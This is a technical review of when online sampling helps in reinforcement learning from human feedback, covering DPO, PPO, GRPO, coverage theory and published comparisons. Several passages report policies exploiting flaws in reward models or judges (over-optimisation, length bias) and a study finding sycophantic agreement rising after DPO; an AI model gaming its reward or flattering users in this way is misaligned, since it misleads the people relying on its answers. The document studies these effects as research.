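# When online exploration helps in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the roles of reward-model quality and training stability

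## The training loop and what makes it online

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and therefore to every possible response to a prompt. Pre-training on large amounts of text makes the model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer, and RLHF turns many of these choices into a training signal.

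Some versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback train only on answers collected beforehand, while others have the model write new answers throughout training and score them as they arrive. Researchers call the second kind "online", but they use the word for several different things. This section goes through the training loop step by step to distinguish them.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

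Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Experts, or sometimes a stronger model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those responses. One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. Another copy stays frozen as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which later stages use to measure how far the policy has moved.

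The next step is to collect comparisons. In the standard pipeline described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and a human labeller marks the better one, giving a preference pair with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. In practice people often reuse public datasets in which other models wrote the responses, and the labels may not come from paid annotators. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) uses 14 such datasets, ranging from about 7,000 pairs to 500,000. Some have human labels, some have GPT-4 labels, and others use upvotes on web forums as a proxy for preference.

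The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

People pick the better of two responses about 73% of the time when the rewards are 0 and 1, and about 95% of the time when the rewards differ by 3. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these percentages.

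Assuming a single scale of reward limits which preferences a reward model can represent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three labellers each rank three answers consistently, but a two-to-one majority prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Most of the field still uses Bradley-Terry, as an approximation that has worked well enough.

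The reward model is usually the fine-tuned model again, with the layer that predicts tokens swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training it means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

over the preference pairs. A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 costs 0.31, and the same gap the wrong way round costs 1.31. Everything the reward model has to go on about these people's preferences is in the pairs. For responses unlike any in the dataset, its scores are an extrapolation, and those may be the very responses that the policy will soon be writing.

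### The objective and its optimum

The policy's job is now to earn a high score without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty, with $\beta$ either held constant or adjusted during training to hit a target divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single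 high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives a dull response with probability 0.9 and a better one with probability 0.1. Their rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential multiplies the better response's weight by $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, raising it from 0.1 to 0.74, while the dull response's weight stays at 0.9. Dividing by the total of 1.64 gives the better response a probability of about 0.45, so the optimal policy still gives the dull response more often, despite its lower reward. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 raises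 the multiplier to $e^{4}\approx 55$ and the better response's probability to about 0.86. It also raises the KL divergence from the reference policy from 0.41 to 1.58, a larger increase than the initial one from 0 to 0.41.

The policy still moves to the second response with probability 0.86 if the reward of 1 is a mistake and people would dislike that response. Optimising a flawed score further eventually leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the true reward (what people actually want) falls.

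### Updating the policy

With only two possible responses, we can calculate the optimum in one line. For a real model, we can't compute $Z(x)$ because the sum runs over every possible string of text. We can either sample responses and shift the policy slightly towards those that score well, or rearrange the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual choice in early RLHF. In each round, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and each response's reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. A separate value model predicts this reward from each partial response. PPO makes tokens that led to a better result than predicted more probable and the rest less probable, while clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time. PPO needs a lot of memory because the policy, value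 model, reward model and reference policy must all be loaded at once.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, so their advantages are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5. The usual version also divides these by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and that prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. GRPO is best known from mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it also works with scores from a reward model.

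Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes the algebraic way. Take logarithms in the formula for the optimum and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same constant for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry looks only at differences, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences with no reward model in it. Putting that formula into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of the optimum, gives the DPO loss:

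$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $h(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio: the policy's probability for the response, divided by the reference policy's.

The two-response example shows the step in reverse. At $\beta=0.25$, the probability of the better response went from 0.1 to 0.86, a ratio of 8.6, and that of the dull one went from 0.9 to 0.14, a ratio of 0.16. The logarithms of those ratios differ by 4, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, the original reward gap. A policy and its reference together therefore define an implicit reward model. Each DPO update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward model currently ranks in the wrong order.

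DPO in this form needs no separate reward model and generates no responses during training, so it takes much less compute than PPO and is much easier to run. In an ideal case with no optimisation error, the two methods reach the same policy from the same data. Otherwise they can differ. Zeng and colleagues point out that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while putting probability on responses that the preference pairs contain no information about.

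The DPO loss does not require old pairs, however, and online DPO applies it to pairs the policy has just written. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a single DPO step before moving to the next prompt. The larger model judges each pair in both orders, because such judges tend to favour responses in a particular position. Alternatively, a reward model can score several responses, and the best and worst then form the pair for the DPO loss.

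### Three choices inside one word

Calling one of these methods "online" settles less than it seems to, because the word covers three separate decisions.

How online training is depends partly on which version of the model generates the responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept one copy of the model for generating responses and another for training, and varied the number of training steps, $s$, between synchronisations. Every response comes from the latest policy when $s=1$, and from the model as it was before training when $s=\infty$. They also used intermediate values of 5, 10 and 100. Iterative DPO is a coarser version of this method, with a fresh batch of responses after each full round of training.

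As training changes the policy, old responses become less typical of what it would write. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio of policy probability to reference probability passed $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Responses written by another model differ from the policy's own even before training starts. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, a small model, assigned clearly lower probabilities to responses from Google's PaLM 2 than to its own. In reinforcement learning, a response from the current policy is called on-policy, and one from another model or an older version of the policy is called off-policy. This distinction is separate from whether training is online, so a run that keeps generating responses while training partly on last week's is both online and off-policy.

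The developer also decides who or what labels the responses, which could be a reward model frozen after its initial training, a reward model retrained as new comparisons come in, people, or an AI judge. The word "online" causes the most confusion here. Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy writes the responses and some preference function, which may be a frozen reward model, labels them on the spot. By that definition, PPO is always online. In the 2019 paper, "online data collection" means gathering new human labels during training and periodically retraining the reward model on them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls its baseline "offline RLHF" because all the preference labels were collected before policy training began, even though the policy trains entirely on its own fresh samples. Its "online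 RLHF" collects new choices from a simulated labeller on every batch of 64 prompts and adjusts the reward model each time. The paper reports that online beats offline, but both methods use fresh samples, so the comparison is between refreshed and frozen labels. From here on, this report uses "online" only for fresh responses and states the source of the labels separately.

The remaining decision is whether to steer the sampling. Under passive exploration, the policy's own randomness is the only source of novelty. The passive procedure in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) draws one response from the policy, then keeps drawing until it gets a different one. Active exploration changes the sampler or the objective to favor uncertain or rare responses, often by adding an exploration bonus to a DPO-style loss.

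The passive approach can miss good responses that the reference policy rarely writes, a problem that *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes in general terms. Suppose the earlier example had an excellent third response, with a reward of 3, that the reference policy writes only once in 10,000 tries. At $\beta=0.25$, the optimal policy would give it about 72% of the probability, but 16 responses sampled from the reference policy have only a 0.16% chance of including it.

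The common methods then line up as follows, in their usual forms.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Who labels or scores them | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed dataset, often from other models | People or an AI judge, before training | None |
| Iterative DPO | The policy, refreshed once per round | A reward model, or people between rounds | Usually passive |
| Online DPO | The current policy | An AI judge or a frozen reward model | Passive |
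| PPO | The current policy | A reward model, usually frozen | Passive |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups | A frozen reward model or an answer checker | Passive |

### The question in exact form

In most reinforcement learning, it is unsurprising that fresh interaction helps. A program learning a board game, for example, finds out who won each time it plays. RLHF with a frozen reward model is different. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the reward model learned from the same preference pairs that an offline method would train on directly. Sampling produces new text, but no person has looked at it. If the quality of the reward signal is the bottleneck, it is far from obvious that fresh samples should help much.

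Some comparisons favor offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, ran DPO offline and online with the same reward model. Offline DPO climbed to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and held there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was much noisier. *CroCo* attributes the online result to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding and amplifying whatever the reward model overrates.

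Comparisons that favour online training also need care because the two methods may use different labels. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, offline DPO learned from existing human labels, while online DPO learned from a large model's judgments of new pairs, so the runs differed in both labels and samples. A fair test must hold the human input fixed. With a frozen reward model, both methods must start from the same comparisons; if people label new responses during training, both methods must get the same number of labels. The test must also measure success by the true reward, or by a much stronger model as a proxy, because a policy trained against a reward model will nearly always score well on that model. The question is then when scoring fresh samples raises the true reward, given equal human labels.

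## How much fresh samples have gained over fixed data

Among recent studies, the one by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta comes closest to that test. They used the same scorer in every run and varied the number of training steps between synchronisations. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, which also generated all the responses for the offline run. This is a tougher baseline than offline training on another model's answers, because the responses are on-policy when training begins.

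They compared the methods on mathematics and on chat. The maths problems come from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and the program Math-Verify gives a response 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Each DPO pair consists of one correct and one incorrect response picked at random, and training skips problems whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. The chat prompts are 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores the chat responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. The chat models are tested on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with a stronger language model as judge. The AlpacaEval figure is a win rate adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

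| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not run | not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
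| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline training helped everywhere, but online DPO gained about twice as much on maths and two to four times as much on chat. On AlpacaEval, an older judge, GPT-4-1106, scored the starting model at 27.3, offline DPO at 53.2 and online DPO at 83.1, again about twice the gain. The online and offline scores differ by around four standard errors on the NuminaMath test, but on a third maths test, AMC23, the scores of 28.8 offline and 32.9 online are too noisy to tell apart. GRPO scored close to online DPO on most measures, so the choice between them mattered much less than whether the responses were fresh.

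The samples did not have to be very fresh, though. On maths, a generator up to 100 steps out of date did as well as one that was always current. With 64 problems in a batch, that is 6,400 problems between refreshes. Chat training needed more frequent refreshes. It takes only about 32 steps to go through the whole chat prompt set, so an interval of 100 would leave the generator three full passes behind, and training with that interval was too unstable to use. Intervals of 5 and 10 came close to fully online training, except when GPT-4o judged the 10-step model on Arena-Hard and gave it 43.0, against 50.4 for the online model. GPT-4-1106 rated the same two models almost equal, at 59.4 and 60.1. Semi-online training also lets many machines generate the responses for an interval in parallel without waiting for the next update.

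In the maths comparison, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference policy periodically, while the offline run kept the original one, so part of the gap may come from those updates. On chat, the reference stayed fixed in every run. All the DPO runs on a given task used the same learning rate and the same $\beta$. If offline training would have done better with other settings, the table overstates the gap. The error bars come from sampling many answers from each trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

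It is unclear how much of the gain in chat scores people would notice. Athene-RM-8B gives higher scores to long responses, and the online and semi-online policies learned to write longer ones. Lanchantin and colleagues partly corrected for this by choosing checkpoints on a length-normalised reward, but that reward came from the same model that had supplied the training signal. After online DPO on 1,000 prompts, the 8B model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, far above the 43.5 of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It remained behind the larger model on Arena-Hard, at 50.4 against 56.4, and its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. It probably did become better at chat, but some of its AlpacaEval score seems to come from learning what judges prefer. Mixing maths problems into the chat training raised Math500 to 57.3 and kept the chat gains, so online training doesn't have to make a model worse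 at maths.

### The same preference pairs, used two ways

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already run a more tightly controlled comparison on smaller models. Their design held the human input fixed. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model on a public set of human comparisons, and this model then stood in for people. It relabelled the whole dataset, and the offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a proxy preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled fresh responses during training. The policies and proxies each had 770 million parameters.

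Both policies used the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-m\right)^2\right]$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. IPO instead pulls the gap towards a fixed target $m$, which depends on the regularisation strength, and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. The online and offline versions differ only in where $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from.

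The gold model then compared each policy's responses on 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which was hard to beat because it had been trained online against the gold model itself. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy. They treated this divergence as a budget, to see how much the responses improved for a given distance from the start.

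They did this on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. Both curves rise and then fall on every dataset, as over-optimisation sets in. The online curve reaches a higher peak on all four, and online training generally wins more often at the same KL divergence. The peaks differ most on summarisation and helpfulness.

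Tuning can't explain this result, because it favoured the offline side. Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and two training lengths for offline training, but only one configuration for online training. The number of human labels can't explain it either. Compute could still explain part of it, since the online method trains an additional model and generates text throughout, and KL divergence doesn't measure that extra compute. The proxy and the gold model also come from the same T5 family of language models, so they may share errors that a proxy and real people would not. If so, the proxy would predict the gold model's preferences better than it would predict people's, and the experiment would overstate the benefit of online training.

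### Testing simpler explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better only because a changing policy produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. They saved every labelled pair from an online run to use as offline training data. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, since the updates would be the same, so they shuffled them. Training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original fixed dataset, even though the prompts, responses and labels were the same as in the online run.

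This suggests that the policy learns most from a response while it is still likely to write something similar. The timing need not be exact, since light shuffling did no harm and performance fell only as the shuffling became heavier. This fits the later finding that a generator several steps out of date works about as well as a current one. The Chatbot Arena data were a partial exception, because the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result, so coverage may explain most of the gap on that dataset.

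Better responses didn't close the gap either. In another offline dataset, the final online policy generated both responses to every prompt, and the gold model labelled them. Unlike the online runs, offline training on these data had strong responses from the first step and labels directly from the gold model. Even so, it improved only slightly on the supervised starting policy and ended far below the policy that had generated the data. Standard theory predicts at least one step of improvement over that policy. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes the policy that generated the data gives every possible response some probability, which no real dataset reflects.

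The responses' closeness to the starting policy mattered more than their quality. Pairing a response from the supervised policy with one from an online policy after 800 steps gave better results than pairing responses from the 800-step and final policies. The original dataset was also hard to beat, and its responses resembled the supervised policy's own because that policy had learned from them. Making the two responses in a pair more different did not reliably help when both were far from what the policy would write.

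Poor ranking accuracy doesn't seem to explain why offline policies write worse responses than online ones. An IPO or DPO policy is also an implicit reward model, so it can be tested on how well it ranks pairs of responses. Offline policies peaked at around 70% accuracy, while the proxy preference models ranked about 70–90% of their training data correctly. But among the offline runs, ranking accuracy predicted the win rate poorly. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones even though they ranked slightly under half of the fixed pairs correctly, no better than guessing.

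The probabilities of the winning responses fell in every run, most sharply in the offline ones, which may help explain how this can happen. A policy can lower the loss by making the winner less likely and the loser even less likely, which shifts probability to responses outside the pairs. An online policy may do the same for a while, but if the newly likely responses are bad, they soon appear in its samples and are ranked low.

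To test whether the gap came from contrasting winners with losers, Tang and colleagues also tried a "Best-of-2" loss, which raises the probability of the winner and ignores the loser. Online training kept its advantage on every dataset they tested except Chatbot Arena, where offline training did slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs closely matched online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly for contrastive losses such as IPO, while coverage explains much more of the gap when the policy only imitates winners.

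The order of the data also mattered less for larger policies. With policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy, the gap between online training and shuffled online data narrowed on two of the three datasets. The gap between online training and the original fixed dataset also narrowed, but more slowly. On Chatbot Arena, online and offline training performed similarly at 3 billion parameters. Later results with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that large chat models can still benefit from fresh samples, since the gap between online and offline training was large on WildChat prompts.

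Other comparisons found effects that differ in size and even in direction. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO after they improved PPO's implementation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) also found an online advantage when both methods used the same preference comparisons. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led by an average of only 0.7 points, and in *CroCo*, online DPO lost. A gain is the most common result, but its size varies between setups.

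### What open models do in practice

Developers who publish their methods often use offline and online training in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this in unusual detail for the Allen Institute for AI's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which went through supervised fine-tuning, then offline DPO, then online reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The institute's earlier *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes much the same order.

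The DPO pairs for the reasoning models need no human labels or judge, because the preferred response always comes from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The online stage uses about 105,000 prompts. Programs check maths answers, run tests on code and verify that responses follow precise instructions, while Qwen3 32B scores general chat from 0 to 1. Generation and training run at the same time, so the samples are slightly off-policy.

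Ettinger and colleagues ran the stages in different combinations for the 7B reasoning model. The average below covers ten benchmarks, three of which also appear separately: LiveCodeBench for programming, AIME 2025 for competition maths and IFEval for following precise instructions.

| Stages | Average | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 70.1 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
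| SFT, offline DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT, online RL | 71.9 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, offline DPO, online RL | 74.1 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

Offline DPO alone added 2.6 points, online training alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, so the gains were nearly additive. The scores come from one run each, and differences of a point on a single benchmark mean little. More importantly, DPO learns from the contrast between two outside models, while the online stage learns from answer checkers and a judge. The table therefore shows that both stages are worth having, but not how the DPO stage would have done with fresh samples and the same labels.

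The success of this DPO stage is a little surprising because a large contrast between off-policy responses did not help in the experiments of Tang and colleagues. Here the policy wrote neither response, and the contrast was essential. Further supervised training on the Qwen3 32B responses alone cut an earlier checkpoint's average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Much of Olmo 3's supervised data came from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, so the winning responses may have been closer to the policy's own than their origin suggests. That may explain why DPO worked here, but nobody seems to have tested it.

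In these results, online training on fresh samples improved the skills that the reward measured most reliably, but chat quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, fell. The 32B reasoning model's AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 after supervised training to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of online training and 69.1 after 2,300. Over the same stages, its score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, went from 37.0 to 34.4, then rose to 47.6 and 68.1. The 32B model without long reasoning also gained on AlpacaEval from DPO, rising from 42.2 to 69.7, and then fell to 59.8 after online training.

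Online training also took a lot of compute. A full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per job, while the first online run for the 32B reasoning model took about five days, and its extension took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Generating responses used about five times as much GPU capacity as updating the model at 32B, and about 14 times as much at 7B.

Benchmark averages can hide harm from the offline stage too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B goes along with users when it shouldn't. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the online stage. Preference pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised the rate more than pairs labelled by a GPT judge, even though neither set was about agreeing with users.

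Mistral AI used online preference training for its 3, 8 and 14 billion parameter models. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that this improved alignment with human preferences "significantly" over both supervised training and offline variants. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss weights both responses by these probabilities, so a near tie has less influence than a clear win. Any response that falls into an endless loop loses. Fresh samples help here because a fixed dataset from other models would rarely contain this policy's particular loops. The reasoning models get supervised training, then GRPO, then online DPO to improve their conversation.

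The order of the stages isn't settled. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), which trains IBM's Granite 4.1 models to resist instructions hidden in their input, runs five rounds of GRPO against a reward model and puts DPO last. The reason is specific to that goal, since the GRPO rounds don't train resistance to hidden instructions and might weaken it if they came after DPO.

Even with fresh samples, the form of the feedback can make a large difference. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, compares RLHF with on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes the response and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF, which gives each response a single reward, reached 80.7 after 160 steps. On creative writing the two scored about the same, 71.0 and 71.2,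 though distillation again needed only about a third of the steps. Both methods are online, so comparing either with offline DPO would mix the benefit of fresh samples with the benefit of its form of feedback.

The strongest recent case for staying offline comes from agents that search the web, where each fresh sample takes money as well as computing time. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, found that 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained an 8B agent offline, with supervised training on 33,000 research transcripts and then DPO on 21,000 pairs sampled from the resulting agent. It scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of hard web searches in Chinese, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained online. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained online, scored 31.8.

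These agents differ in their base models and training data, so their ranking is weak evidence about the effect of online training. Scores for the same agent before and after its online stage are more useful, and Zhou and colleagues list two such cases on this test. WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

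## What sampling from the current policy adds: coverage of responses missing from the data

A dataset of preference pairs contains a tiny share of the responses a language model could write, and offline training gets no direct information about the others. Sampling from the current policy shows what it has started to write, including responses unlike any in the dataset. Even without new labels, training can use these samples to penalise the policy for moving too far from the reference policy. If a person or a reward model also scores the samples, the policy can learn from the scores too.

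### A perfect fit with a bad policy

In their comparison of PPO and DPO, Xu and colleagues gave a very small example of what can go wrong offline. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy writes responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never writes response 3. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which response 1 beat response 2. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

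$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{a}{b}\Big) = \log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The loss starts at 0.69, when $a=b$, and falls towards zero as $b$ approaches zero. It depends only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$, so the probability of response 3 does not affect it. A policy that always writes response 1 fits the data perfectly, but so does one that writes response 1 with probability 0.1 and response 3 with probability 0.9, even though nobody has judged response 3.

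The RLHF objective rules this policy out because its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, which include response 3:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0} = \infty$$

The formula for the optimal policy gives the same answer, because a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability for any finite reward. DPO starts from the same objective, but its loss compares the policy with the reference only on responses in the dataset, so it does not penalise shifting probability to response 3.

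Xu and colleagues also proved more generally that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that does so. They also trained small neural networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

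A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. Suppose the reference policy writes response 3 once in 10,000 tries. The KL divergence of the bad policy is then about 8, and the penalty guards against moderate errors in the reward model but not large ones. With $\beta=0.25$ and scores of 1 and 0 for responses 1 and 2, the optimal policy writes response 3 with probability 0.0002 if the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 1, and with probability 0.37 if the score is 3.

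### What each method needs from the data

The example of Xu and colleagues is a little unfair to DPO because it assumes that response 1 would win every time, which under Bradley-Terry means an infinite difference in reward, and it lets DPO's implicit reward be completely wrong. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes both assumptions and still finds a failure. Suppose the rewards are finite and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on each of the first two responses. The errors cancel in the comparison, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But at $\beta=0.1$, both probabilities are $e^{-0.1}\approx 0.905$ times what they should be. The missing 9.5% can go to response 3, which makes the KL divergence infinite again.

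Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, it still does so after the probabilities of all the responses covered by the data are scaled down by the same factor and the remaining probability is spread over the other responses in any way. The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent therefore requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible response, but supervised learning can only make it right on average over responses like those in the data.

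Song and colleagues turned this into conditions on coverage, assuming that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. Offline methods such as DPO need global coverage:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}} \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

This means that no policy can be more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference policy to write any response. That requirement is unrealistic for language. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability below $10^{-510}$. A policy that always writes that response is more than $10^{510}$ times as likely to write it as the reference policy is, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be above $10^{510}$.

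Online RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies close to the reference:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{loc}} \qquad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2B}{\beta}$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. The limit of $2B/\beta$ follows from the objective, on which the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference policy. The reference policy's KL penalty is zero, and the trained policy's average score can be at most $2B$ higher than the reference policy's, so the trained policy's penalty can be at most $2B$.

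Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the reward, explicit or implicit, on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues proved that DPO falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by at most a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and online RLHF by at most a constant times $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so the online guarantee is never worse. They also proved that neither DPO nor IPO has any guarantee without global coverage.

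The online guarantee fails if the reward model can give unlimited scores, though in practice developers usually clip or normalise them. Its local constant can also be enormous. With $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a policy can stay within the KL limit of 20 while giving a response a probability of 0.5, about $e^{40}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Song and colleagues have to assume such cases don't arise.

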